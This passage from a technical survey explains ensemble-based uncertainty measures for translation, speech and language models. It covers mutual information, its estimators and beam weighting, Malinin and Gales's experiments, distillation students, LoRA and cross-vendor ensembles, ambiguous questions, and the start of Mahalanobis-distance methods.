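The difference between the two averages is small in translation and larger in speech recognition. Malinin and Gales do not explain it. One possible reason is that sequence averaging can soon depend mostly on a single model. If one of ten models gives every token 10 percent more probability than the others do, then after fifty tokens its weight is 117 times that of any other model, or 93 percent of the total. That would be appropriate if one of the ten models were the true one, but not if all ten are rough approximations, since a small advantage on the text so far is a poor reason to ignore the other nine.

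*Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) points out that token averaging needs the probabilities from every model at each step. All the models must therefore fit on one graphics processor, or several processors must keep exchanging data. Token averaging also can't use commercial services that don't return token probabilities. Sequence averaging avoids coordinating the models at each step but requires more comparisons between candidate outputs in minimum Bayes risk decoding. For ten models and twenty candidates, it needs 4,000 comparisons instead of 400.

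### What sampled outputs can estimate

MI and RMI both compare the models with the predictive posterior, written P̄ here for either kind of average. They differ in whose outputs they average over. MI uses the outputs that each model would write by itself:

MI = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_y P_m(y | x) [ln P_m(y | x) − ln P̄(y | x)]

RMI uses the outputs that the ensemble would write:

RMI = Σ_y P̄(y | x) [ln P̄(y | x) − (1/M) Σ_m ln P_m(y | x)]

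Samples from the ensemble are therefore the right ones for RMI. Averaging the quantity in brackets over S samples gives an estimate that approaches the true RMI as S grows:

RMI₁ = (1/S) Σ_s [ln P̄(y^(s) | x) − (1/M) Σ_m ln P_m(y^(s) | x)]

For any one output, the bracket is the ensemble's log-probability minus the average log-probability of its members. It can't be negative, and it is zero when each token of that output has the same probability under every model.

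Another estimate uses the whole next-token distribution at each step, like the second entropy estimate for a single model. The KL divergence between two distributions over texts is a sum over positions. At each position, it is the divergence between the two next-token distributions, averaged over beginnings drawn from the distribution on the left of the "‖". For RMI, that distribution is P̄, so the ensemble's own samples supply the right beginnings:

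RMI₂ = (1/S) Σ_s Σ_l RMI(y_l | y₁^(s), …, y_{l−1}^(s), x)

This also approaches the true RMI. Adding up token-level MI along the ensemble's samples, however, does not approach the true MI, because the distribution on the left of the "‖" in MI belongs to an individual model, so the beginnings should come from that model.

A less extreme version of the example with A and B shows the size of the error. One model gives A a probability of 0.9 at both positions, and the other gives it 0.1.

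| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Sequence averaging | Token averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| AB | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| BA | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| BB | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Under sequence averaging, the entropy of the four outputs is 1.165 nats and each model's own entropy is 0.650, so the true MI is 0.514. At each position on its own, the two models are the opposed pair from the previous section, with an MI of 0.368. Adding the two positions gives 0.736, which is more than ln 2 (0.693), the largest MI that two equally weighted models can have.

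The shortcut overestimates the second token's contribution. After an A, model 1 is nine times as likely as model 2 to be generating the text, so there is less left to learn about which model is right, and the second token contributes only 0.146. The shortcut treats the models as equally likely again, which counts part of the same disagreement twice. More samples would not correct this, because the shortcut gives 0.736 for every sample in this example.

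RMI can be estimated correctly on the same example, where its true value under sequence averaging is 1.243. The estimate from log-probabilities is 1.516 if the sample is AA or BB (probability 0.82) and 0 if it is AB or BA (probability 0.18), so its average is 1.243. The estimate from whole distributions is 1.243 for any single sample if it uses the updated weights at the second token.

EPKL has the same problem as MI because it also averages over the outputs that individual models would generate. To estimate either one properly, each model has to generate its own outputs and the other models have to score them. Ten models with one output each give 100 model-output pairs. RMI requires almost no extra computation under token averaging, because the ensemble has already computed every model's probability for every token it generated.

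Malinin and Gales still include the shortcut estimates of MI and EPKL in their tests. The estimates respond to disagreement between the models, even though they do not equal the true MI and EPKL. Later work has reused these estimators. For example, *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (2023) cites Malinin and Gales for the approximations. It uses only mutual information for simplicity, although RMI has the stronger guarantee.

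### Weighting the outputs of a beam search

Random samples are expensive, and a working translation system has usually run a beam search anyway. Malinin and Gales therefore reuse the B outputs that the search returns, which are called *hypotheses*. These are not random draws, so a plain average would count the least probable hypothesis as much as the best one. Their solution is to give each hypothesis an *importance weight*:

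π_b = P̄(y^(b) | x)^(1/T) / Σ_k P̄(y^(k) | x)^(1/T)

The weights add up to one, and the weighted sum replaces the average over samples. The temperature T controls how much the less probable hypotheses count. It applies only to the weights and does not change how the models generate text.

Suppose that a beam search returns three hypotheses with probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01.

| | Weight of best hypothesis | Weight of second | Weight of third | Entropy estimate |
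|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 2.66 |
| T = 10 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 3.21 |

For simplicity, the last column leaves out the division by length. Neither estimate is close to the true entropy. If these are the three most probable outputs, every missing output has a probability of at most 0.01. The missing outputs together account for 84 percent of the probability, so the true entropy is at least 4.29.

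The same limitation affects RMI. Its estimate becomes exact as the number of random samples grows, but beam search systematically leaves out improbable outputs, and repeating the search returns the same hypotheses. The convergence guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the beam-based scores in the experiments. These scores can still rank inputs well, and AUROC and PRR measure only ranking.

The best temperature depended on the task. Malinin and Gales used T = 10 for translation and T = 1 for speech recognition when they scored inputs by all the hypotheses in the beam. In speech recognition, a higher temperature made detection of unfamiliar inputs worse. They suggest that competing translations can all be good and so contribute useful information, whereas a recording has only one correct transcription, so the competing hypotheses are mostly mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but anyone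 applying the method to another task would have to choose T again.

### Detecting bad translations and transcriptions

Each translation ensemble has ten models with the standard Transformer-big architecture. The speech ensemble has six models trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. To test error detection, Malinin and Gales ranked each ensemble's outputs by each score and calculated the PRR, measuring quality by sentence-level BLEU for translations and word error rate for transcriptions.

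Measures of total uncertainty performed best. For English–German translation, the best RMI estimate had a PRR of 0.289, barely above that of token entropy and far below the 0.458 of the output's log-probability. These results give no reason to separate knowledge uncertainty from other uncertainty for finding bad translations.

Suppose that a source sentence contains an ambiguous word, and every model gives each of two translations a probability of 0.5. The models agree completely, so RMI is zero, but the output has an even chance of being wrong. Its log-probability reflects that risk. Subtracting data uncertainty excludes harmless variety in wording from the measure, but it also excludes ambiguity and noise that cause errors.

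The version of RMI computed from log-probabilities detected errors best among the measures of knowledge uncertainty. Like the log-probability itself, it depends on the tokens in the output, not on the alternatives to them. In translation, many of those alternatives are harmless synonyms.

Scores based on token averaging also tended to detect errors better than scores based on sequence averaging. The trend was similar whether the outputs came from a token-averaged or a sequence-averaged search, so the advantage seems to come from the scores themselves rather than from using the same probabilities for scoring and search. Malinin and Gales have no explanation for it.

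Rejection worked better for speech than for translation. Part of the gap may come from how the experiment measured quality. Word error rate counts actual mistakes, whereas BLEU is only a proxy for quality and can be low for a good translation whose wording differs from the reference. Malinin and Gales suggest comparing uncertainty with human ratings instead, which would be more reliable but more expensive.

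BLEU may also favour log-probability over RMI. It gives low scores to unusual but correct wording, so log-probability does better for flagging that wording, while RMI stays low if all the models assign it similarly low probability. Some of the lead of 0.458 over 0.289 could therefore come from the metric, but it is hard to tell how much without human ratings of the same outputs.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

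Malinin and Gales also tested whether they could use each score to distinguish new kinds of input from the ordinary test set, regardless of output quality.

For the speech models, the new inputs were harder recordings from LibriSpeech, recordings of meetings, and French speech. Detection became easier as the recordings became less like the training data. Total uncertainty gave the best results, but the choice of measure made little difference. A model trained on clear English speech spreads out its probability when the sound is unfamiliar, so entropy and log-probability can already be used to detect such inputs.

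Malinin and Gales suggest that unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect in speech recognition than in translation because a recording contains information about the speaker, background noise and microphone as well as the words. This gives a speech model many signs that something has changed, while a translation model receives only a string of tokens. Translation also has high data uncertainty even on familiar inputs, which can hide the additional uncertainty from unfamiliar ones. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty should therefore matter more in translation.

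Malinin and Gales tested the English–German system on several kinds of unfamiliar input. The ensemble had difficulty telling news sentences from LibriSpeech transcripts, which are also in English but differ from news in both subject and structure. It detected news sentences with their tokens in random order almost perfectly. All the tokens in a shuffled sentence are familiar, so the ensemble's uncertainty evidently responded to their order.

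The system did badly at detecting French input, because it copied the French with high confidence. The AUROC of total uncertainty was between about 0.18 and 0.27, depending on the estimate, which is far worse than guessing. At 0.18, the ensemble was more certain about the French sentence than about the English one in 82 percent of pairs. German input had a similar effect because the system copied it too.

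An AUROC below 0.5 is still informative, since reversing the score would turn 0.18 into 0.82. But the reversed score would not work in a deployed system, because it would accept shuffled sentences, on which the ensemble is very uncertain. To choose the score's direction, an operator would need to know in advance which kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

RMI reached an AUROC of up to 0.796 on the French sentences under token averaging, without any reversal of its scores. This is the strongest result for RMI in the paper, because total uncertainty was systematically wrong on these sentences.

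An invented example shows how RMI can detect copying. Two models assign the same probabilities when translating an ordinary English sentence, but different probabilities when copying a French one. At every step, each model splits its probability between the output token and one alternative.

| Per token | English sentence | Copied French sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1's probability | 0.50 | 0.99 |
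| Model 2's probability | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Averaged probability | 0.50 | 0.895 |
| Negative log-probability | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| RMI | 0 | 0.09 |

Log-probability rates the copy as much safer than the translation. RMI rates the translation as safer, because the models assign identical probabilities to its English tokens but different probabilities to the copied tokens. RMI would also fail if both models gave the copied tokens a probability of 0.99.

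Even with an AUROC of 0.796, the French sentence gets the lower score in about one pair out of five. A program that identifies the input language would be a simpler safeguard against this mistake.

### Where the copying comes from

Copying the source sentence is a known fault of translation systems. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) links it to noise in the training data, where some supposed translations are copies of the source. The study compared the token-by-token log-probabilities of a copy, the reference translation and the beam search output. Once a copy enters the beam, it soon displaces the other candidates.

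Suppose, for example, that each of the twenty tokens in a normal translation has probability 0.5. A copy starts with a token of probability 0.001, but each of its remaining nineteen tokens has probability 0.98, because the model has learned that text that starts as a copy continues as one. The complete copy is then about 700 times as probable as the translation. A search that keeps only the best first token will never find the copy, but a wide beam might.

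*Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) measured the effect by deliberately adding copies to training data. When about 10 percent of the training examples were copies, beam search produced around 50 percent copies, while minimum Bayes risk decoding kept the share below 10 percent. The study concludes that beam search is at least partly to blame for a fault that people usually attribute to the model or its training.

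Neither study tested French input to an English–German system, so they do not establish the cause of Malinin and Gales's result, but they suggest that it depends on the training data and the search as well as on the uncertainty measure. The 2018 study also tried two remedies that need no ensemble. One removes poor sentence pairs before training, and the other discards any finished hypothesis that overlaps with the source by at least 50 percent. A system with these safeguards might copy less, and total uncertainty might then work better on foreign input.

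### Simpler measures of disagreement

Other researchers had already measured disagreement between translation models without using information theory. Most of them obtained their models by *Monte Carlo dropout*, which runs one network several times, switching off a random part each time. Malinin and Gales applied the same kinds of score to their ensembles, so readers can compare the formulas on the same models.

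One approach measures how much the probability of an output varies between models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Back-Translation with Uncertainty-based Confidence Estimation*, kept a translation fixed and recomputed its probability several times with dropout. They wanted to improve *back-translation*, which creates extra training data by translating text from the target language into the source language. Sentence pairs with low confidence would count less in training.

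| Weight of each artificial sentence pair | BLEU of the resulting system |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 46.23 |
| Probability from one ordinary run | 45.41 |
| Mean probability over dropout runs | 45.22 |
| Score based on variance | 46.77 |
| Score based on variance divided by mean | 47.05 |

Weighting the back-translated data by variance improved the system, while weighting it by probability alone made the system worse than no weighting. However, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, report that the scores that worked best for back-translation did not predict translation quality well. They measured quality by human ratings on a 100-point scale for six language pairs. Malinin and Gales recommend this kind of evaluation over BLEU.

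The variance of a probability can understate disagreement between models, because small probabilities can only have a small variance. Suppose that two models assign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 to one output, and 0.005 and 0.0005 to another. The models differ by a factor of 1.25 on the first output and a factor of ten on the second, yet the variance is about 500 times as large for the first. Using the variance of the log-probabilities corrects this, giving 0.012 for the first output and 1.33 for the second.

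Malinin and Gales tested the variance of both length-normalized probability and length-normalized log-probability, and extended the scores from one hypothesis to several. The variance of log-probability is related to RMI. Under sequence averaging, the RMI term for a single output is the log of the mean probability minus the mean of the log-probabilities. When the models differ only slightly, this is about half the variance of their log-probabilities. For the close pair above, the RMI term and half the variance are both 0.0062. For the distant pair they are 0.55 and 0.66, so the approximation gets worse as the disagreement grows.

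The other approach compares the texts that the models produce and ignores their probabilities. Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020), in *Wat zei je?*, had a model translate each sentence several times with dropout and compared every pair of translations by BLEU:

BLEU variance = average of (1 − BLEU(y_i, y_j))² over all pairs

The measure is zero when all the translations are identical and one when no two have anything in common. Fomicheva and colleagues use the same idea with a different similarity score, Meteor. Malinin and Gales test a version called cross-BLEU, and for speech they use word error rate instead of BLEU.

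Xiao and colleagues tested BLEU variance in a setting much like Malinin and Gales's French test. They trained a German–English model on 4.6 million sentence pairs and gave it Dutch, which shares many word forms with German. BLEU variance clearly separated the two languages. It averaged about 0.48 even for the shortest translations from Dutch, while the highest average for translations from German was 0.28, for those of more than fifty words.

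BLEU variance succeeded because the model, when given Dutch, produced different nonsense in each run rather than copying the sentence. Its outputs included fragments such as "rivalrivalrival" and "bankrbankrbankr". If every run had returned the same Dutch sentence, every pair would have had a BLEU of one, and the uncertainty would have been zero. BLEU variance therefore cannot detect the identical copies that caused trouble in the English–German system, but RMI can still detect them if the models assign the copies different probabilities.

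BLEU variance was less useful on familiar inputs. Xiao and colleagues found that an ordinary beam score did slightly better than the dropout-based scores on English–German news when the training set was large. With training sets of 50,000 or 100,000 pairs, the dropout-based scores began to do better. However, their method also outputs a different translation, the one most similar to all the others, so some of the difference in BLEU between methods may come from the quality of the translations rather than the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

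In Malinin and Gales's comparison, the information-theoretic measures usually did better than these simpler scores, though sometimes only marginally, and variance scores beat RMI in two cases. Cross-BLEU also takes more computation, because every model must run its own search to produce the texts being compared. Variance scores, like RMI, need only the probabilities that an ensemble has already computed, so RMI's advantages over them are its accuracy and clearer interpretation.

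## Cheaper ensembles and ensembles of large language models

An ensemble of ten models needs ten times the memory of one model and about ten times the computation for every output. This was practical for Malinin and Gales, who used dedicated translation models. A language model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so ten of them need about 160 gigabytes for the weights alone. Methods that need fewer resources either use one network in place of several or share most of the weights among the members.

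### Several models from one network

*Dropout* is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't depend on any single one. Engineers normally switch it off after training. The simpler translation measures in the previous section used Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves dropout on and treats repeated runs of the network as an ensemble. This needs no extra training or memory, but an ensemble of ten still takes ten runs per output.

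It is less clear that the resulting disagreement measures missing knowledge. Consider a single unit that adds up terms wᵢxᵢ, drops each term with probability q, and scales up the surviving terms by 1/(1 − q) to keep the average the same. The variance of its output is

variance = (q / (1 − q)) Σ (wᵢxᵢ)²

The amount of training data affects this variance only through the weights. Raising the dropout rate q from 0.1 to 0.3 nearly quadruples the variance without changing what the network has learned. Young found a similar dependence on an arbitrary setting in ensembles of linear models, but there the variance was still largest for inputs that the data didn't cover. With dropout, an input gets a high variance simply because its terms are large. Many large language models are also trained without dropout, so switching it on afterwards removes parts of a network that was never trained to work without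 them.

### Training one model to reproduce the spread

*Distillation* trains a single student model to imitate a larger model or an ensemble. Ordinarily, a student distilled from an ensemble learns the average of the members' predictions, so it keeps much of the ensemble's accuracy but loses information about how much the members disagreed. For example, an average of (0.5, 0.5) could come from members that all predicted (0.5, 0.5) or from members split evenly between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).

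Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, proposed a student that also learns the spread of the ensemble's predictions. It outputs the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over predictions, instead of a single prediction. A Dirichlet has one positive parameter α per class. Dividing each parameter by the sum of all the parameters gives the mean prediction, and a larger sum means the predictions lie closer to that mean. The three Dirichlets below are over two classes and have the same mean.

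| Parameters | Likely predictions | Total uncertainty | Data uncertainty | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50) | Close to (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 |
| (1, 1) | All equally likely | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Mostly near the extremes | 0.693 | 0.386 | 0.307 |

To train the student, Malinin and colleagues run every ensemble member on the training inputs and store the predictions. They then adjust the student to maximize the likelihood of those predictions under its Dirichlets. The trained student needs only one run per input, and total uncertainty, data uncertainty and MI can be computed exactly from the Dirichlet parameters it outputs.

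On training examples, most ensemble members make nearly certain predictions, to which an untrained student's Dirichlet assigns almost no probability. Training therefore starts with flattened versions of both the predictions and the Dirichlet, then gradually removes the flattening. Malinin and colleagues found this step essential on images.

Their experiments used ensembles of 100 small image classifiers. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, they measured how well each system's uncertainty separated familiar pictures from photographs of scenes. The AUROC was 0.756 for a single network's total uncertainty and 0.884 for the ensemble's MI. An ordinary distilled student reached 0.738, and the Dirichlet student's MI reached 0.838. A single student network therefore kept most of the ensemble's advantage, but only when it had learned the spread of the ensemble's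 predictions.

The student has to learn about unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, which is difficult because the predictions of an ensemble's members vary least on their own training data. In a test with points on a plane, the student's estimate of knowledge uncertainty was low in some areas far from any training example. Adding training points from those areas, labelled only with the ensemble's predictions, corrected the estimates. With extra pictures from another dataset, the AUROC on the scene photographs rose from 0.838 to 0.865. This works well if the extra data resemble the unfamiliar inputs that the system will receive, which nobody can be sure of in advance.

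A single Dirichlet can also have the wrong shape if the ensemble members' predictions fall into several clusters, because it has to spread over the gaps between them. On unfamiliar pictures, the student's uncertainty was consistently higher than the ensemble's, though this did not appear to harm the ranking.

### Modelling logits instead of probabilities

Dirichlet students are hard to train for translation, where the model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties*, by Fathullah, Xia and Gales (2023), attributes the difficulty to the Dirichlet loss, which produces large corrections for improbable tokens and small ones for probable tokens. Almost every token in a large vocabulary is improbable, so training mostly adjusts the parameters that matter least. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution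 Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) had proposed a partial remedy, which is to summarize the ensemble's predictions as a Dirichlet and then train the student to match that summary.

Fathullah and colleagues drop the Dirichlet and model the *logits*, the raw scores z that a network converts into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

For each token k, their student predicts a typical logit μ_k and a scale σ_k, which are the parameters of a *Laplace distribution*, a sharply peaked curve with long tails. Apart from a constant, the loss for one ensemble member's logit is

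|z_k − μ_k| / σ_k + ln σ_k

Its slope with respect to μ_k has size 1/σ_k no matter how far μ_k is from the member's logit, so a few extreme logits can't dominate training. With a Gaussian, the slope would grow with that distance.

Adding the same constant to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two members can make identical predictions with very different logits. Fathullah and colleagues remove such differences by subtracting ln Σ exp(z_j) from each logit, which turns it into a log-probability. They also keep the ordinary distillation loss, so the student still learns the ensemble's average prediction. To measure uncertainty, the system draws several sets of logits from the student's Laplace distributions, converts each set into probabilities, and treats the results as predictions from separate models. The student runs only once, so this takes little compute compared with running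 several networks.

The main comparison was with ensembles of five translation models. The students learned from *snapshot ensembles*, whose members are saved at different points of one training run. Training such an ensemble takes 1.5 times as long as training a single model, while training five models separately takes five times as long. The English–German systems trained on 4.5 million sentence pairs and the English–Russian ones on 58 million. The table gives the AUROC for using knowledge uncertainty to separate news sentences from three other kinds of text.

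| Unfamiliar text | Five models, En–De | Dirichlet student, En–De | Laplace student, En–De | Five models, En–Ru | Dirichlet student, En–Ru | Laplace student, En–Ru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical articles | 0.619 | 0.571 | 0.731 | 0.532 | 0.529 | 0.634 |
| Reddit comments | 0.637 | 0.656 | 0.668 | 0.690 | 0.694 | 0.702 |
| Specialized Wikipedia articles | 0.440 | 0.362 | 0.488 | 0.603 | 0.600 | 0.702 |

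The Laplace student was designed to imitate an ensemble, but it beat the five models in all six comparisons, by about 0.10 or more in three of them. Its English–German translations were about as good as theirs (BLEU 27.1 against 26.7), and it had 78 million weights instead of 305 million.

Length is part of the explanation. The English–German ensemble became more confident as its translations grew longer, and the medical and Wikipedia texts may contain longer sentences than the news. This bias would lower the ensemble's uncertainty on unfamiliar text and may account for the AUROC values below 0.5. The Laplace student's total uncertainty hardly depended on length.

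Fathullah and colleagues also fitted Laplace distributions directly to the five models' logits, without training a student. The AUROC of knowledge uncertainty rose from 0.619 to 0.721 on the medical articles and from 0.440 to 0.554 on the Wikipedia articles, but fell from 0.637 to 0.561 on Reddit comments. Most of the gain on the longer texts therefore seems to come from the Laplace distribution rather than from what the student learned. Applying a length correction to the ensemble's own scores might produce some of the same gain. The experiments tested the detection of unfamiliar inputs, so it is unclear whether the student's scores would also identify bad translations.

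Shifts, a 2021 benchmark by Malinin and others, had already used Reddit comments as unfamiliar input. Its translation task tested how well English–Russian systems translated such text and how well their uncertainty scores reflected their mistakes.

### Small additions to one large model

For large language models, the most common way to save memory is *low-rank adaptation*. It leaves a pretrained weight matrix W unchanged and learns a small addition, called an adapter, during further training on a particular task (*fine-tuning*):

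W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With B of size 4,096 × 8 and A of size 8 × 4,096, the adapter contains 65,536 weights, or 0.4 percent as many. Ten adapters trained from different random starting values therefore add about 4 percent to the memory for that matrix. Each member still has to process the input and generate or score the output.

*Bayesian low-rank adaptation* avoids training ten adapters. One version trains a single adapter and draws variants of it with the Laplace approximation that Wimmer and colleagues used on small classifiers. Shared-weight ensembles save even more memory. In one design, each member multiplies every entry of W by a factor for the entry's row and a factor for its column, which adds 8,192 numbers per member instead of 65,536.

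Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) note in *The Illusion of Certainty* that ensembles of large language models are usually limited to fine-tuning because of the compute required, citing Balabanov and Linander (2025) as an example. Such ensembles probably cannot reveal gaps in what the original model learned. In standard LoRA, the matrix B starts at zero, so every member is the same pretrained model before fine-tuning. If that model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 as the capital of Australia, so does every member, and fine-tuning on legal contracts is unlikely to make their answers diverge.

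Suppose three adapters assign "Sydney" probabilities of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96. Their MI is 0.0007 nats. If three separately pretrained models assigned it probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.2, the MI would be 0.31 nats.

Adapters might still help indirectly, if small changes to the weights affect poorly learned answers more than well learned ones. But disagreement can also vary for a less interesting reason. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, small random changes to the difference between their logits, with variance v, produce

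MI ≈ v p(1 − p) / 2

If v is the same for every input, MI is highest when p is 0.5 and falls towards zero at either extreme. It then ranks inputs exactly as the original model's entropy does, so the extra models add no information. An adapter ensemble is useful only to the extent that v is larger where the model lacks knowledge. To test this, researchers would need to compare v for facts that are in the pretraining data with v for facts that are not, using a model whose pretraining data they can search. Good results on questions outside the fine-tuning task would not be enough, because pretraining may cover those questions well.

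### Disagreement between vendors' models

Models from different companies differ in their pretraining as well as in their random starting values. They also divide text into different tokens, so we can't simply average their next-token probabilities. Tomov and colleagues compare answers instead. They sample 30 answers per question from each model, group them by meaning, and use the probabilities of the groups as the model's prediction. They then calculate the MI of an ensemble of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. This requires 90 sampled answers per question but no training.

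On TriviaQA, whose questions are supposed to have one correct answer, the MI of this ensemble had a *concordance* of 0.85. Concordance is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher score is also the one where the model's distribution is further from the truth. Guessing gives 0.5, as with AUROC. The result suggests that models from different vendors make different enough mistakes for their disagreement to be informative, but they are also trained on much of the same web text and can repeat the same false claims.

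### Questions with several valid answers

Tomov and colleagues' main concern is what happens when a question has more than one correct answer. Let p\* be the true distribution over answers and p the model's distribution. They split the cross-entropy between the two:

CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\*‖p)

The first term is the ambiguity of the question. They call the second term epistemic uncertainty, but it compares the model with the truth, so it is an actual error, not an estimate of one.

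When only one answer is correct, H(p\*) is zero and the error is −ln p(correct). High entropy then puts a lower bound on the error. For example, with two possible answers, an entropy of 0.50 nats or more means neither answer has a probability above 0.8, so the error is at least −ln 0.8, or 0.22.

Low entropy can't give the same guarantee, because a model may be certain of the wrong answer. It does give a probabilistic one if the model is accurate on average. If γ is the lowest probability that the top answer can have at a given entropy threshold, the share of low-entropy answers with an error of at most −ln γ is at least

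1 − (average error) / (−ln(1 − γ) × share of answers below the threshold)

Suppose the average error is 0.3, half of the answers have an entropy below 0.20, and γ is therefore 0.95. At least 80 percent of those answers then have an error of 0.05 or less. If only a tenth of the answers were below the threshold, the formula would give no guarantee. The argument extends to ensembles because MI cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction. A high MI therefore also implies a high entropy and a large error.

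These guarantees no longer hold when there are several correct answers. If a model splits its probability equally between two answers, it may have matched the true distribution exactly, or only one of the answers may be correct. No formula that uses only the model's distribution can distinguish these cases.

Disagreement doesn't solve the problem. In one question, Tomov and colleagues ask for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, and they estimate that the true distribution is 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. Two models could each give 0.99 to one name and 0.01 to the other.

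| Preferred names | Averaged prediction for Elsa | MI | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa and Elsa | 0.99 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Elsa and Anna | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

MI ranks the two cases in the wrong order. This shows that MI can fail, but not how often. By definition, MI equals the expected error of the members' average prediction if the truth is equally likely to be any one member's prediction. Two models that each predict only one valid answer violate that assumption.

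To measure how often the scores fail, Tomov and colleagues added estimates of p\* to two existing sets of ambiguous questions, giving 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. They counted how often each answer occurs in English Wikipedia together with the question's keywords, and used an entailment model to check that the passages state the fact. For *Frozen*, the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna. The table gives each score's concordance as a range over the three base models, with a single value for their ensemble.

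| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.80–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.61–0.67 |
| Highest answer probability | 0.74–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.58–0.64 |
| SAR | 0.79–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.60–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.80–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.60–0.66 |
| Small network trained on hidden states | 0.69–0.73 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| MI of the three-model ensemble | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

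Every score performed worse, including iterative prompting, which was designed for ambiguous questions and measures how much misleading context changes the answers. The ensemble's MI performed close to chance on MAQA. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores were higher when the error was lower. Replacing Wikipedia with either of two other large text collections hardly changed the results.

The problem was worse with larger models on MAQA. The concordance of semantic entropy on TriviaQA rose from 0.78 with the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 0.93 with the 27-billion-parameter version, but on MAQA it fell from 0.69 to 0.52. The small model often has learned none of the correct answers, so its answers vary and its high entropy still indicates missing knowledge. The large model more often has high entropy because it has learned several correct answers.

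The drop on AmbigQA was less severe than its concordance suggests. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for detecting AmbigQA questions on which Gemma 3 12B had an error above 0.41 nats, compared with 0.54 on MAQA. Many AmbigQA questions resemble ordinary trivia because they have one dominant answer.

The unambiguous control, TriviaQA, also contains some ambiguous questions. *A²Search* (2025), a paper on training models to find alternative answers, roughly estimates that 7 percent of TriviaQA questions have other valid answers. These are probably too few to explain the high concordance on TriviaQA, and removing them might raise it.

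A more important limitation is the definition of error. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always right, yet its error is 0.89, the same as for a model that gives the only correct answer to another question a probability of 0.41. Wikipedia mentions measure how often people write about each princess, and a user who asks for one name doesn't need a model to reproduce that ratio. Tomov and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies with unlimited data. Their results are therefore strong evidence that the scores don't measure how well a model has learned a distribution of answers, but weaker evidence about selective generation, where the question is whether the one answer shown to the user is wrong.

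### What later benchmarks take from Malinin and Gales

Papers that evaluate uncertainty measures on large language models can credit Malinin and Gales without testing their ensemble measures, so these measures can easily seem more widely tested than they are. In 2023, the method table of *LM-Polygraph* credited Malinin and Gales with ensemble measures for tokens and for whole sequences, but the paper's results tables contain no ensemble scores. In 2024, a benchmark of the same software by Vashurin and colleagues left ensembles out of its method table and credited Malinin and Gales with "Monte Carlo normalized sequence entropy", the length-normalized sequence entropy of a single model.

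Malinin and Gales deserve the credit for that estimate, but they computed it from the averaged prediction of an ensemble and compared it with measures of disagreement. The benchmark version uses a single model, for which MI, RMI and EPKL are all zero, so it doesn't measure knowledge uncertainty in their sense. In the 2023 results for Llama 2 on conversational questions, with quality measured by word overlap, length-normalized entropy had a PRR of 0.30, compared with 0.44 for plain sequence probability, but these figures don't show how well RMI performs.

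It is also worth checking how the ensemble formulas in the 2023 appendix average over pairs. Malinin and Gales include each model paired with itself in EPKL, which is why subtracting MI gives RMI. The appendix leaves those pairs out but still subtracts MI, so for the opposed pair it gives an RMI of at least 1.39 instead of 0.511.

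## Distance from the training data

A density measure compares a new input with the model's training data and, unlike an ensemble, needs only one model. To set it up, an engineer runs the trained model on a sample of training examples, stores the hidden states, and fits a probability distribution to them. A new input gets a high uncertainty score if its hidden states are improbable under that distribution. Scoring takes little extra computation because the model computes the hidden states anyway.

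Measuring distance from the training data could help where output probabilities are misleading. Malinin and Gales's translation models assigned high probability to their output when they copied French sentences, but the hidden states of a French sentence may still be unlike those of the English sentences in the training data.

### Mahalanobis distance

The usual choice of distribution is a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. It has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the hidden states vary in each direction and how those variations go together. The *Mahalanobis distance* (MD) of a vector z from the mean, in its squared form, is

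MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

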